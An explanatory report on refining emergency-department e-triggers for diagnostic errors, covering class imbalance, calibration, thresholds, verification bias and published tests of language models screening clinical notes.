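*Incorporating Machine Learning Driven Factors in the Design of Electronic-triggers* describes an attempt to refine three broad triggers with machine learning. Of 124,053 consecutive visits to one academic emergency department, 5,791 met a trigger. Multiplying the number of visits that met each trigger by that trigger's positive predictive value gives the expected number of errors among them.

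| Trigger | Visits | PPV | Errors this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return visit with admission within 10 days | 4,159 | 5.2% | 216 |
| Move from a ward to intensive care within 24 hours | 1,415 | 8.2% | 116 |
| Death within 24 hours of admission | 217 | 6.5% | 14 |
| All three | 5,791 | 6.0% | 346 |

The total of 346 is an extrapolation. In their paper on trigger-based strategies, which covers the same visits, Mahajan and colleagues report that reviewers read 462 triggered records. The reviewers cleared 279 after a quick first reading and found 32 errors in a detailed review of the other 183, including 11 in patients with sepsis. With so few confirmed cases, the true total could easily be a hundred higher or lower.

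The team trained six models on balanced data, in which the two classes are equally common, and tested them on both balanced data and data with the natural mix of classes.

| Measure | Balanced test set | Natural mix |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80 to 97% | 72 to 95% |
| PPV | 82 to 100% | 0 to 16% |
| F1 score | 0.79 to 0.97 | 0.00 to 0.23 |

Accuracy is the share of all records that the model classifies correctly. The F1 score combines PPV and sensitivity in a way that stays low if either is low:

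F1 = 2 × PPV × sensitivity / (PPV + sensitivity)

The right-hand column is the relevant one because a hospital has to work with the natural mix. At best, one flag in six was correct, compared with about one in 17 for the triggers alone, and at worst none were. If the best PPV and the best F1 score belong to the same model, that model caught roughly 35 to 50% of the errors. The researchers conclude that machine learning slightly improves the triggers, which seems fair.

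They also compared models trained on reviewed records with models trained on trigger status, and the comparison brought out further factors linked to errors.

### Why PPV collapses

Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in every setting. The table shows its results for the same 346 errors in three settings, assuming for now that the untriggered visits contain no errors.

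| Test set | Errors | Error-free records | Correct flags | Wrong flags | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 346 | 346 | 277 | 35 | 89% |
| Triggered records | 346 | 5,445 | 277 | 545 | 34% |
| All visits | 346 | 123,707 | 277 | 12,371 | 2% |

The classifier performs equally well in all three rows. It flags one error-free record in ten, but the number of error-free records grows from 346 to almost 124,000.

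To convert a PPV from one mix of records to another, we can divide sensitivity by the share of error-free records that the classifier flags, then multiply the result by the odds of an error in the new mix. Here, 80% divided by 10% gives 8. Among triggered records, the odds of an error are 346 to 5,445, or 0.064, so the odds for a flagged record are about 0.51, which is a PPV of 34%.

By this shortcut, the rarity of errors does not seem to fully explain the drop in PPV in the published results. A PPV of 82% on a balanced set corresponds to a multiplier of 4.6, which would give a PPV of 22% among the triggered records, but the best model reached only 16% on the natural mix. Either errors were rarer in that test set than among triggered records generally, or the models did worse on it than on the balanced one.

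Small numbers could account for some of the gap. If the team set aside a fifth of the 32 confirmed errors for testing, the test set held about six errors, and a PPV of 100% could come from a handful of flags. Another possible cause is balancing the data by copying errors before splitting the records, which can put copies of the same error in both the training and the test data. Nothing published shows that this happened here, but a buyer who sees excellent results on a balanced test set should ask whether the records were split first.

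The shortcut also explains much of the success in Veterans Affairs hospitals. The dizziness trigger there flagged records that contained a diagnostic error 48% of the time, so even the hypothetical classifier above would have had a PPV of 88% on those records. A hospital where only 6% of flagged records contain an error may gain more from narrowing its trigger than from a better model.

### What accuracy, AUC and precision-recall curves hide

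Accuracy is a poor measure when errors are rare. A classifier that flagged no records would be 94% accurate among the triggered visits and 99.7% accurate among all visits, so the best accuracy on the natural mix, 95%, is unimpressive. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers have mistaken this flaw in accuracy for a problem with imbalanced data. In their simulations with an event rate of 1%, models trained on the natural mix typically had a sensitivity of 0% at the default threshold of 50%. The models ranked patients well, but hardly any patient's risk was above 50%, and lowering the threshold solved the problem.

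The AUC does not depend on how common errors are, so it is useful for comparing models across hospitals, but it does not show how many flags will be wrong. Many researchers therefore also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots PPV (called precision here) against sensitivity (called recall) at every threshold. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) gives both figures for ten clinical datasets, and four of them show how far apart the two can be.

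| What the model predicts | Share of positive cases | AUC | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undiagnosed diabetes | 4.0% | 0.83 | 0.13 |
| Self-reported diabetes | 13.9% | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Diabetes in Pima women | 34.9% | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Survival of sepsis | 92.6% | 0.70 | 0.97 |

The first three models rank patients about equally well, but their precision-recall areas differ almost sixfold. The model in the last row has the worst AUC of the four, yet its precision-recall area is nearly perfect because it predicts survival, which is the outcome for most patients. Random scores would have reached about 0.93. A precision-recall area therefore means little without the share of positive cases beside it, and a figure from a triggered sample is not comparable with one from all visits.

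AUC and precision-recall area can rank two models differently. When Andersen and colleagues trained a model of low blood sugar in intensive care on balanced data, its AUC rose from 0.88 to 0.91, but its precision-recall area fell from 0.22 to 0.19.

Both areas also average over thresholds that no hospital would use. If a safety team can read 500 of the 124,053 visits, it can flag 0.4% of them, so the parts of the AUC that cover false-alarm rates of 10, 30 or 60% are irrelevant to that team. A developer should therefore also report the PPV and sensitivity at the planned number of flags, on the natural mix, with the raw counts. Both areas also depend only on the order of the scores, so dividing every predicted probability by ten would leave them unchanged.

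### Balancing the training data

Developers usually compensate for the shortage of errors in the training data in one of four ways. Random undersampling discards error-free records until the two classes are the same size. Random oversampling duplicates error records instead. SMOTE, the Synthetic Minority Oversampling Technique, creates artificial error records. It takes a real error record, finds its nearest neighbors among the other error records (usually five), and places a new record somewhere on the line between the original and one of those neighbors. Class weighting leaves the data unchanged but penalizes the algorithm more heavily for misclassifying an error record.

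A classifier's biggest problem is usually having too few errors to learn from, and their share of the records matters less. In *Diagnosis Prevalence vs. Efficacy in Machine-learning Based Diagnostic Decision Support*, Alon, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained models to predict the main diagnosis of intensive care patients. The average F1 score was 0.28 for the 50 most common diagnoses and 0.03 for the 1,000 most common. Some of that drop comes from having more diagnoses to choose between, but even among the 50, the six rarest scored zero.

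Undersampling makes the shortage worse because it throws away real records. In one of van den Goorbergh's scenarios, it reduced 2,500 patients with an event rate of 1% to about 25 with the event and 25 without. Ordinary logistic regression could then no longer find stable weights for the 24 predictors. A hospital with 32 confirmed errors would be in much the same position.

Balancing the training data raises sensitivity at the default threshold of 50%, which is probably why it remains popular. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues illustrate this with data on 3,369 premenopausal women who had surgery for a tumor in or near the ovary, 20% of whom had a malignant tumor. At the default threshold, a model trained on the natural mix had a sensitivity of about 30% and a specificity of 96%. Balancing the training data brought both to around 70 to 78%. Leaving the data unbalanced and lowering the threshold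 to 19%, the share of malignant tumors in the training data, also brought both into that range. The AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 in every case.

Balancing the data made the predicted probabilities too high. Researchers measure this with the calibration intercept, which is 0 when predictions are right on average and negative when they are too high. The intercept was close to 0 for the models trained on the natural mix and between −1.32 and −1.50 for those trained on balanced data. The scale is logarithmic, so an intercept of −1.5 means that the predicted odds of cancer were about 4.5 times too high. In the simulations with an event rate of 1%, the intercept after balancing was −4.5 or lower, so the predicted odds were at least 90 times too high. This is almost exactly the expected error, since balancing such data multiplies the odds by 99.

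Later work on real data mostly agrees. Andersen and colleagues retrained models for their ten datasets, which covered 605,842 patients, using three balancing methods. Balancing left the AUC the same or slightly lower, with a median change between −0.002 and −0.01 depending on the method. All three methods worsened the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome.

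Liu (2026) reports more favorable results for SMOTE in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*. Across five public datasets and two kinds of tree-based model, the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies was 5.2 percentage points without balancing, 5.8 with class weights, 6.1 with SMOTE, 6.4 with oversampling and 18.6 with undersampling. In the dataset where negatives outnumbered positives 70 to 1, undersampling increased the gap from 0.8 to 39.5 points. Based on a control experiment, Liu attributed most of this increase to the small size of the remaining training set, about 50 records.

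Class weights appear to do little harm in these figures, but that may not hold for other models. In logistic regression, giving each error a weight of 16 has the same effect as adding 15 copies of it, so the probabilities will be just as wrong. Trees that keep splitting until each branch contains only one class are much less affected by weights.

In theory, undersampling can help because it spreads low probabilities apart, as Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi point out in *When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?* If a developer keeps one in ten error-free records, risks of 1% and 2% become 9% and 17%, which are harder to confuse. But the model also learns from fewer records, so its scores become noisier. Undersampling improves the ranking only when the spreading outweighs the noise, and that can vary from one patient to the next. The theory fits the exception that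 Andersen and colleagues found. Their model of low blood sugar had 3.7 million measurements, so it could lose most of them without becoming much noisier, whereas confirmed diagnostic errors number in the dozens.

### Turning a balanced score back into a probability

If a developer has discarded error-free records at random, a formula can undo the distortion. Suppose p is the true probability of an error for a certain kind of record, and b is the share of error-free records that the developer kept. All the errors stay, and the error-free records shrink by the factor b, so the score in the balanced data is

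s = p / (p + b(1 − p))

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = b s / (b s − s + 1)

To balance all 124,053 visits, a developer would keep 346 of the 123,707 error-free records, so b is 0.0028. A score of 0.9 from the resulting model means a probability of error of about 2.5%. Each error-free record in the balanced data stands for about 357 real ones, so odds of 9 to 1 in that data become 9 to 357 across all visits. If the developer balanced only the triggered records, b would be 0.064, and the same score would mean 36%. A clinician who sees only the score can't tell which probability applies.

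The formula assumes that the choice of which records to discard depended only on their class, so it doesn't work for matched pairs of visits like those Enayati and colleagues planned to use. Matching also hides the effect of the matched features. For example, if both groups have the same ages, the model cannot learn that older patients are at greater risk.

The formula also fails after SMOTE. When Liu applied it, the average gap rose from 9.0 to 9.6 points, probably because SMOTE changes what errors look like as well as how common they are. Andersen and colleagues warn that the artificial patients it creates can have impossible combinations of values, and this risk seems high for hospital records full of yes-or-no codes.

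The alternative is to recalibrate the model on records it has not seen. Platt scaling fits a logistic regression that predicts the outcome from the model's score. Isotonic regression fits a rising curve of any shape. In Liu's tests, either method reduced the gap after SMOTE to about 2 points. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, caution that Platt scaling was not designed to correct for undersampling. They conclude that it may be suitable if it would also have worked on a model trained on all the data. Undersampling shifts the log-odds by a constant. Platt scaling can undo this shift exactly if the software uses the log-odds as its input, but not if it uses the raw probability.

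In Liu's study, balancing the training data with SMOTE raised the average AUC from 0.850 to 0.867, but recalibration with Platt scaling lowered it to 0.848, partly because it left the model with 30% less training data. Liu did not report results for a recalibrated model trained on the natural mix, which is the comparison a developer needs. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues say that balancing followed by recalibration is worth the effort only if it improves the ranking, and Liu's figures show no such improvement.

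Recalibration also requires setting aside some errors, and 30% of 32 errors is about ten, too few to fit a calibration curve with any confidence. If a hospital has reviewed a random sample of its triggered records, the simplest approach is to train on that sample as it is, because its proportion of errors roughly matches that of the records the classifier will score.

### Setting the threshold

Once the probabilities are roughly right, the threshold follows from two costs. C_fp is the cost of a false positive, a needless review, and C_fn is the cost of a false negative, an error that nobody reads about. Flagging a record with probability p has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_fp, because the review is wasted if there was no error. Leaving it unflagged has an expected cost of p × C_fn. Flagging is cheaper when

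p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

If missing an error is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary review, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. At that threshold, a hospital accepts up to 19 unnecessary reviews for each error found.

Using the default threshold of 50% means treating a miss as no worse than a wasted review, which few safety officers would accept. But for a model balanced on all visits, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of 0.28%, so a hospital that uses this threshold weights a miss 357 times as heavily as a review. If the hospital instead weighted a miss 19 times as heavily as a wasted review, the right cutoff on that model's scale would be about 0.95, and reviewers would not read the record that scored 0.9.

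The ratio is a judgment that depends on the use, so searching past records and checking records before discharge need different thresholds. A miss before discharge can lead to a patient's death, while a miss in a search of past records mostly means the department loses a chance to learn, since the patient has already come back.

Because people disagree about the ratio, researchers often check a model over a range of ratios with a decision curve. For each threshold t, they calculate the net benefit:

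net benefit = (correct flags − wrong flags × t / (1 − t)) / number of records

The fraction t / (1 − t) converts wasted reviews into the same units as errors found. At a threshold of 5%, it is 1/19. The curve compares the model with two simple policies, reading every record and reading none. The next table makes this comparison for the 5,791 triggered records and the imaginary classifier with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It doesn't divide by the number of records, which keeps the numbers readable.

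| Cost of a miss, in needless reviews | Threshold | Read flagged records | Read all triggered records | Read none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −268 | −5,099 | 0 |
| 5 | 17% | 168 | −743 | 0 |
| 19 | 5% | 248 | 59 | 0 |
| 100 | 1% | 271 | 292 | 0 |

This classifier is worth using if missing an error is between about 2 and 71 times as bad as a needless review. If the ratio is lower, the hospital should review no records. If it is higher, physicians should review every triggered record, because the 69 errors the classifier misses matter more than the time it saves. A real classifier would do somewhat better than the table suggests, since the hospital could adjust its threshold to suit the ratio.

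Across all 124,053 visits, the classifier produces 45 wrong flags for each correct one. If one correct flag is worth 19 wrong ones, reviewing the flagged records is worse than reviewing none.

Decision curves also show the practical harm of poor calibration. In the ovarian tumor study, the models trained on balanced data had a negative net benefit at thresholds of 30% and above. At those thresholds, physicians would have done better to treat none of the women as high-risk than to follow the models. These models ranked the women as well as the other models, but they put too many women above the threshold.

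### When reviewers have limited time

In practice, the time available for review often sets the threshold. The classifier above would flag 822 triggered records over the 20 months of the study, or about 41 a month. If reviewers have time for only 20 a month, they should read the 20 with the highest scores, and calibration does not change which ones those are. Calibration does help show whether 20 is enough. Suppose the twentieth record has a 25% probability of containing a diagnostic error. By stopping there, the hospital treats missing an error as only three times as bad as a needless review. If its managers think it is closer to 19 times as bad, the records between 5% and 25% are also worth reading, which is an argument for more reviewing time.

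The same reasoning applies to tools that do not produce probabilities. The program that Marcin and colleagues tested caught every discrepancy at a cutoff of two steps between the diagnosis codes. At a cutoff of five steps, its sensitivity and specificity were both 90%. By a rough calculation, raising the cutoff from two to five would spare reviewers about 46 wrong flags but miss about 10 discrepancies. The higher cutoff is therefore better only if missing a discrepancy is less harmful than doing about five needless reviews.

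### Errors in the records that nobody reads

All these calculations assume that the untriggered visits contain no errors, which is certainly wrong. Reviewers read triggered records because they are more likely to contain an error, so researchers know how often the triggers are right but not how many errors they miss. Calculating sensitivity only from checked records makes it look too high, a distortion called verification bias. Marcin and colleagues note that the sensitivity and specificity of the usual triggers are largely unknown. Their study avoided much of this problem by judging all 1,204 patients, flagged or not.

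Mahajan and colleagues closely read the 34 untriggered records that remained of 251 after a quick first reading, and found no errors. They reported this as a negative predictive value of 100%. But even if the quick reading missed nothing, finding no errors in 251 records is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2%. At that rate, the 118,262 untriggered visits would include about 1,400 errors, four times as many as the triggers caught. The sensitivity of the triggers could therefore be anywhere from 20% to 100%.

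By the disputed estimate that 5.7% of emergency visits involve a diagnostic error, the 251 records should have contained about 14 errors. Either the quick reading missed nearly all of them, or this department's error rate, by its reviewers' standard, was far lower.

As with a proxy label, a random sample of the unflagged records gives the trigger's sensitivity:

sensitivity = errors caught / (errors caught + unflagged records × error rate in the sample)

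If the true error rate among the untriggered visits were 0.5%, those visits would contain about 590 errors and the triggers' sensitivity would be 37%. The table shows how precisely samples of different sizes would estimate that sensitivity, treating the count of 346 errors among the triggered visits as exact.

| Untriggered records read | Errors found | 95% range for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1 | 12 to 97% |
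| 1,000 | 5 | 20 to 64% |
| 4,000 | 20 | 27 to 49% |

A standard formula gives the sample needed for a chosen precision. To estimate a rate r to within d on either side, with 95% confidence, a hospital must read

n = 1.96² × r × (1 − r) / d²

Estimating an error rate of 0.5% to within 0.2 percentage points requires reviewing about 4,800 records. At ten minutes each, physicians would need 800 hours, which explains why so few hospitals do it.

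Samples of about 100 records are common. Marks and colleagues chose that size because it estimates a predictive value to within 10 percentage points, which is precise enough to tell a PPV of 20% from one of 50%. A sample that size is far too small to estimate the error rate among unflagged records, where the difference between 0.1% and 1% determines whether a trigger catches most errors or few of them.

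Reviewers can reduce their work by sampling more heavily from the visits that seem most likely to contain errors. Suppose a classifier ranks the 118,262 untriggered visits, and reviewers read 1,000 of the 10,000 with the highest scores and 1,000 of the rest. If they find 12 errors in the first group and 2 in the second, each error in the first represents 10 missed errors, and each in the second represents about 108. The estimated total is 120 + 217, or 337 missed errors, which puts the sensitivity of the triggers at 51%. One more error in the second group would add about 108 to the estimate, so reviewers should agree on doubtful cases there before anyone calculates the total.

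Checking the classifier alone takes much less record review. In the example, it leaves 4,969 triggered records unflagged, of which about 1.4% contain an error. Reading 500 of them would find about seven errors and place the classifier's sensitivity between 66% and 91%. But this range applies only to records the trigger had already selected. If the trigger catches 37% of all errors and the classifier keeps 80% of those, together they find about 30% of all errors.

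## Using a language model to read the notes

The classifiers described so far learn from labeled examples, but hospitals rarely have more than a few dozen confirmed errors. A large language model can start without labeled examples because its developer has already trained it on a large amount of general text. The hospital gives it a patient's record and written instructions, called a prompt, that define a missed opportunity and specify the form of the answer. The hospital still needs reviewed records, but only to test the model and choose a threshold.

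Unlike the word-counting method that Tabaie and colleagues used, a language model can also distinguish "large abscess" from "no sign of abscess" and connect a complaint at the first visit with a scan at the second.

A language model's main weakness is its threshold for flagging an error. A classifier trained on a hospital's own reviews learns how common errors are there and what the reviewers count as an error. A language model has only the wording of the prompt and what its general training taught it about medical errors, so two models can read the same record and give opposite answers. In published tests, one model flagged 94% of the cases it was given and another found 1 of 18 errors.

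### Six models and 288 triggered records

Marks and colleagues tested six commercial models on 288 emergency records from nine hospitals in one Massachusetts health system. One e-trigger had selected 191 records in which the patient was sent home from the emergency department and then admitted to the hospital within 72 hours. Another had selected 97 in which the patient went to an ordinary ward and needed intensive care within 24 hours.

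Two emergency physicians read each record independently, following instructions based on the Safer Dx form, and another physician settled any remaining disagreement. They found 21 missed opportunities among the returns (11.0%) and 18 among the transfers (18.6%). The first two physicians initially disagreed on 52 records, more than the 39 finally judged to contain missed opportunities, so the standard for judging the models is uncertain.

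Two of the researchers adapted the reviewers' instructions into a prompt, tried it on a few cases with Claude Sonnet 4, and reworded it where the model went wrong. They then gave the same prompt to all six models, which they last ran in March 2026. Each model returned a yes or no, a probability from 0 to 100%, and a short explanation. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages for the yes-or-no answers, and the AUCs are based on the probabilities.

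| Model | Returns: errors found (of 21) | Returns: wrong flags (of 170) | Returns: AUC | Transfers: errors found (of 18) | Transfers: wrong flags (of 79) | Transfers: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18 | 75 | 0.73 | 10 | 28 | 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 72 | 0.68 | 4 | 11 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 35 | 0.69 | 4 | 10 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13 | 52 | 0.70 | 4 | 5 | 0.69 |
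| GPT-5 | 12 | 57 | 0.66 | 6 | 5 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5 mini | 9 | 29 | 0.65 | 1 | 2 | 0.57 |

Among the returns, sensitivity ranged from 43% for GPT-5 mini to 86% for Claude Sonnet 4. The AUCs were much closer together, at 0.65 to 0.73, and the differences may be due to chance. The models ranked the records about equally well, though none did so very well, and they differed mainly in how often they answered yes. Each model's sensitivity was only 1.7 to 2.5 times the share of error-free records it flagged, compared with 8 times for the imaginary classifier used earlier to explain PPV. Even Claude Sonnet 4 raised the PPV only to 19%, from 11% with the trigger alone.

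Most models answered yes much less often for the transfers, and sensitivity ranged from 6% to 56%. GPT-5 had the highest AUC there, 0.82, but this estimate is rough because there were only 18 errors, and values from 0.73 to 0.91 are plausible. Its probabilities ranked the records usefully, but its yes-or-no answers implied too strict a cutoff and caught only 6 of the errors. With a lower cutoff on the probabilities, GPT-5 caught at least 80% of the errors and left 43 of the 97 records unflagged. A hospital should therefore ask for a probability and set the threshold itself.

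Claude Sonnet 4, the oldest of the six models, found the most errors in both groups. This may be partly because the researchers had refined the prompt on that model.

### Agreeing with physicians by answering no

GPT-5 mini had the lowest AUC in both groups, yet it agreed with the physicians more than any other model. Marks and colleagues measured each model's agreement with each physician using Gwet's AC1 and averaged the results. GPT-5 mini scored 0.75 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.31, while the average between pairs of physicians was 0.78.

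This is because both the physicians and GPT-5 mini answered no for most records. The next table compares two of the models, and a program that always answers no, with the physicians' final verdicts on all 288 records. The agreement statistics are recalculated from the counts, so they differ slightly from the published averages.

| | Flagged | Correct flags | Same answer as the physicians | AC1 | Kappa |
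|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 131 | 28 | 174 (60%) | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5 mini | 41 | 10 | 228 (79%) | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| Always "no" | 0 | 0 | 249 (86%) | 0.85 | 0 |

GPT-5 mini flagged about as many records as the physicians, but mostly the wrong ones. The many records that both left unflagged still counted as agreement. Claude Sonnet 4 found almost three times as many errors as GPT-5 mini, but its 103 wrong flags counted as disagreements. The program that always answers no has the highest AC1 of the three, although it finds no errors. The two models have about the same kappa.

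A hospital that chose its model only by agreement with reviewers would have picked the one that missed 29 of 39 errors. Marks and colleagues argue that agreement still matters because reviewers may stop using a model whose judgments are far from their own, which is a fair point about whether a tool will stay in use.

### Reading time saved

The reviewers timed themselves on some of the records and took a median of five minutes per record. At that rate, one physician needs 24 hours to read all 288. For each model, Marks and colleagues found the strictest probability cutoff that still caught at least 80% of the errors, then counted the records left to read. Claude Sonnet 4 did best on the returns, screening out 99 of 191 records, and GPT-5 did best on the transfers. Using each model on the group where it did best cut the total reading time to 12.2 hours. The reading time per error found would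 fall from about 46 minutes to at most about 27 for the returns, and from about 27 minutes to at most about 18 for the transfers.

These savings are probably somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the cutoffs and the best model for each group on the same records they used to measure the savings.

Whether the saving is worth the missed errors depends on how much worse a missed error is than a needless review, as discussed in the previous section. With a sensitivity of just over 80% in both groups, as many as 7 of the 39 errors go unread, along with 135 records that contain none. In that case the hospital avoids about 19 needless reviews for each error it misses. If its managers think a missed error is worse than 19 needless reviews, physicians should read everything the triggers select.

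### A fixed rule combined with a model

*Scalable screening for emergency department missed opportunities for diagnosis*, a preprint from October 2025, appears to come from the same project and covers only Claude Sonnet 4. In addition to the usual triggers, the researchers built a new one that combined a rules engine with the model's judgment. It applied to patients who returned and were admitted to the hospital within nine days with an "emergency care-sensitive condition" (one for which prompt emergency treatment matters). The combination flagged 110 of 207 such cases, or 53%.

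The 110 missed opportunities that the researchers say they identified are only flags. A physician who did not know the model's answers reviewed a sample of 40 cases, from which the researchers estimated a PPV of 45% and an NPV of 100%. By that estimate, about 50 of the 110 flags were real errors. The narrow trigger accounts for part of the PPV, since flagging all 207 cases without the model would give a PPV of about 24% (50 of 207).

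The sample is also small. If half of the 40 cases came from the flagged group, the true PPV could be anywhere from 26% to 66%. If the 20 unflagged cases contained no errors, there could still be up to about 13 among all 97 unflagged cases.

The preprint also claims that reading only the flagged records cut review time by up to half "without missed errors". The model caught every error only in the smallest group, which had five errors among 28 patients who returned within ten days and needed intensive care. In the two larger groups, it missed 3 of 21 errors and 8 of 18. The researchers presented the same results at a conference in May 2026 as *Screening for Emergency Department Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis Using Large Language Models* (2026), so the two reports count as one piece of evidence.

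### Judging from two diagnoses alone

A model flags many more cases unnecessarily when it has little to read. In *Emergency Department Revisit Quality Review Screening*, Handler, Robles-Granda and colleagues (2026) studied 99 patients who had made two emergency visits within 14 days at an American hospital group. They showed three clinicians and GPT-4 only the main diagnosis from each visit and asked whether each pair of visits deserved a closer look. The clinicians flagged 21, 11 and 7 of the 99 pairs, while GPT-4 flagged 93.

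As with changed diagnosis codes, the two labels alone cannot separate a missed disease from a new one, so the clinicians focused on how serious the second diagnosis was. Each additional point on a 100-point seriousness scale raised the odds that they answered yes by about 8%, so ten points roughly doubled them. GPT-4 did not select cases this way. It is an old model, and the researchers did little to refine its prompt, so the 94% figure is weak evidence about current models. It does show that a model may almost always answer yes when asked "could this be an error?"

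Handler and colleagues then tried a different design that uses a knowledge graph, a network of linked diagnoses built partly by asking GPT-4o mini many questions about each disease. Their filter flags a pair only if the graph links the two as a possible missed diagnosis or a complication and the second diagnosis is serious enough. At the looser of two cutoffs, 5 of 6 flags were correct, a PPV of 83%. At the stricter cutoff, all 4 flags were correct. But the clinicians had together picked out 28 pairs, so the filter found only 18% of them at the looser cutoff and 14% at the stricter one.

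Handler and colleagues defend the low sensitivity by arguing that hospitals seldom review returns after 72 hours. Four of the five correct flags came from patients who returned after six or seven days, whom a 72-hour trigger would have missed. The argument is reasonable, but the evidence is very thin. A flag counted as correct if any of the three clinicians wanted a closer look, and no one opened the records to see whether an error had occurred. The researchers also designed the filter after studying the same 99 pairs.

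### Telling an altered note from its correct twin

Reviewed records are scarce, so many researchers test models on correct notes in which they have changed one sentence to introduce an error. In one example, the altered note lists *Streptococcus pneumoniae* as the cause of an infection instead of the correct *Haemophilus influenzae*. The model classifies each note separately as containing an error or not.

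Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, ran 15 open-weight models, which a hospital can install on its own computers, on four such test sets in English, Chinese and Japanese. They scored each pair of notes together. The both-correct rate is the share of pairs in which the model flags the altered note and also clears its correct twin. A model that flags everything gets half of all the notes right but has a both-correct rate of zero. If a model's answers to the two notes were independent, the rate would be

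both-correct rate = sensitivity × specificity

For a coin toss, the rate is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. It can never be higher than the lower factor, so a model cannot make up for many false alarms by catching every error.

| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Both-correct rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "error" | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 94.2% | 7.2% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 63.6% | 51.4% | 20.0% |
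| UltraMedical 70B | 47.0% | 73.5% | 25.7% |
| Qwen 3-32B | 69.4% | 51.4% | 28.0% |

Only UltraMedical 70B and Qwen 3-32B beat the coin toss. The other 13 models fell below it, mostly because they gave both notes in a pair the same answer, even though one sentence should have changed it, rather than getting the pair backwards. The share of pairs a model gets right, minus the share it gets backwards, equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. For Qwen 3-32B, this difference is about 21 points. It got roughly 28% of pairs right, so it got about 7% backwards and gave both notes the same answer in the remaining 65%. Gemma 3-4B gave the same answer in more than nine pairs out of ten.

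The models often quoted at least part of the altered sentence, though. Zhang and Beheshti asked each model to quote its evidence and, on the main English test set, examined the pairs in which a model had flagged both notes. In 69% of these pairs, the quotation from the altered note overlapped with the altered sentence. In 38%, the model also quoted the corresponding sentence from the correct note as an error.

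The F1 score, a common summary measure, can hide all this. A model that always answers "error" gets an F1 score of 0.67 when half of the notes contain an error. On the main English test set, the three models with the highest F1 scores had the three lowest both-correct rates, so a hospital choosing by F1 would have bought one of the worst models.

Open models of this size are weaker than the leading commercial ones. Zhang and Beheshti also ran GPT-5 mini on that English set, and its both-correct rate was 42.3%, compared with 24.3% for the best open model. By the same calculation, GPT-5 mini was right about nine times in ten when it gave the two notes different answers. Yet it was the weakest of the six models on the real records that Marks and colleagues used, so doing fairly well on altered notes evidently does not guarantee finding missed diagnoses.

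### How much the instructions matter

Small changes in a prompt's wording can sharply change how often a model flags notes. Zhang and Beheshti wrote a second prompt that told the model to prefer "no error" when the evidence was ambiguous. On at least one test set, 7 of the 15 models went from flagging most notes to flagging few. The second prompt did not reliably make the models better at telling the twins apart. The both-correct rate rose for some models and fell for others, by up to 12.8 percentage points. Flagging also varied with the language of the notes. Qwen 3-8B flagged 36% of the Chinese notes and 69% of the Japanese ones.

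Systematic rewriting of the prompt can do more. Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill (2026), in *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes*, had one model answer training examples and a second model read the mistakes and revise the instructions. They tested the original and revised prompts on 925 notes, about half of which contained a planted error. GPT-5 was right on 66.9% of the notes with the original prompt and 78.5% with the revised one. Two physicians had scored 79.6% and 71.6% on the same test. With the original prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 65.8% and Grok 4 67.4%.

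Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. The original prompt gave no guidance on how sure the model should be, and Qwen3-32B flagged 76% of the correct notes in one part of the test. The revised prompt for GPT-5 includes an instruction to be conservative and a reminder that acceptable variations in practice are not errors. A hospital can add such lines by hand. The automatic method is harder to copy because it used 2,189 labeled training notes, and language models were supposed to avoid the need for scarce labels.

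The revised prompt also contains specific medical hints, such as the usual cause of infection in one of the heart valves, which could easily help only with the exam-style notes the method was trained on. But GPT-5 improved even more on hospital notes from another source, from 57.6% to 72.9%, so at least part of the improvement carries over to other kinds of notes.

### Why planted errors are easier than missed diagnoses

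An error planted in a note contradicts the rest of the note, which still describes the patient correctly, so a careful reader can often find it without further information. But a physician who misses a diagnosis writes the whole note, so the history and examination tend to fit the wrong conclusion. The mistake may be an omission, such as not asking a question or not watching a dizzy patient walk.

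Language models detect missing facts much less reliably than wrong statements. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built 500 pairs of consultation notes in which one note was complete and the other had a single flaw. They gave each note and the consultation transcript to eight versions of an automatic checker based on one GPT-family model. When the flaw was an added or altered statement, the checkers scored the flawed note lower in 79 to 94% of pairs. When a fact was missing, they did so in only 50 to 63% of pairs, where chance is 50%. The checkers ran without extended reasoning. A Gemini-family model did somewhat better on omissions, but still detected them far less reliably than altered content.

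The model did better when it first listed the facts established in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method caught 36.9% of the notes with a missing fact and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. A hospital could try the same approach with triggered records by having the model list the warning signs for the final diagnosis and check whether anyone had looked for each. But Fox and colleagues could check the notes against a transcript, which emergency departments seldom have. Without one, a reader can't tell from the record that a patient mentioned a weak arm if nobody wrote it down.

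When researchers plant errors, they also know the correct answers and choose how common the errors are. In the tests above, about half of the notes contained an error, compared with 11% to 19% of the triggered records in Massachusetts. Fox and colleagues found that none of the thresholds they had set on their artificial pairs carried over to real notes from commercial software.

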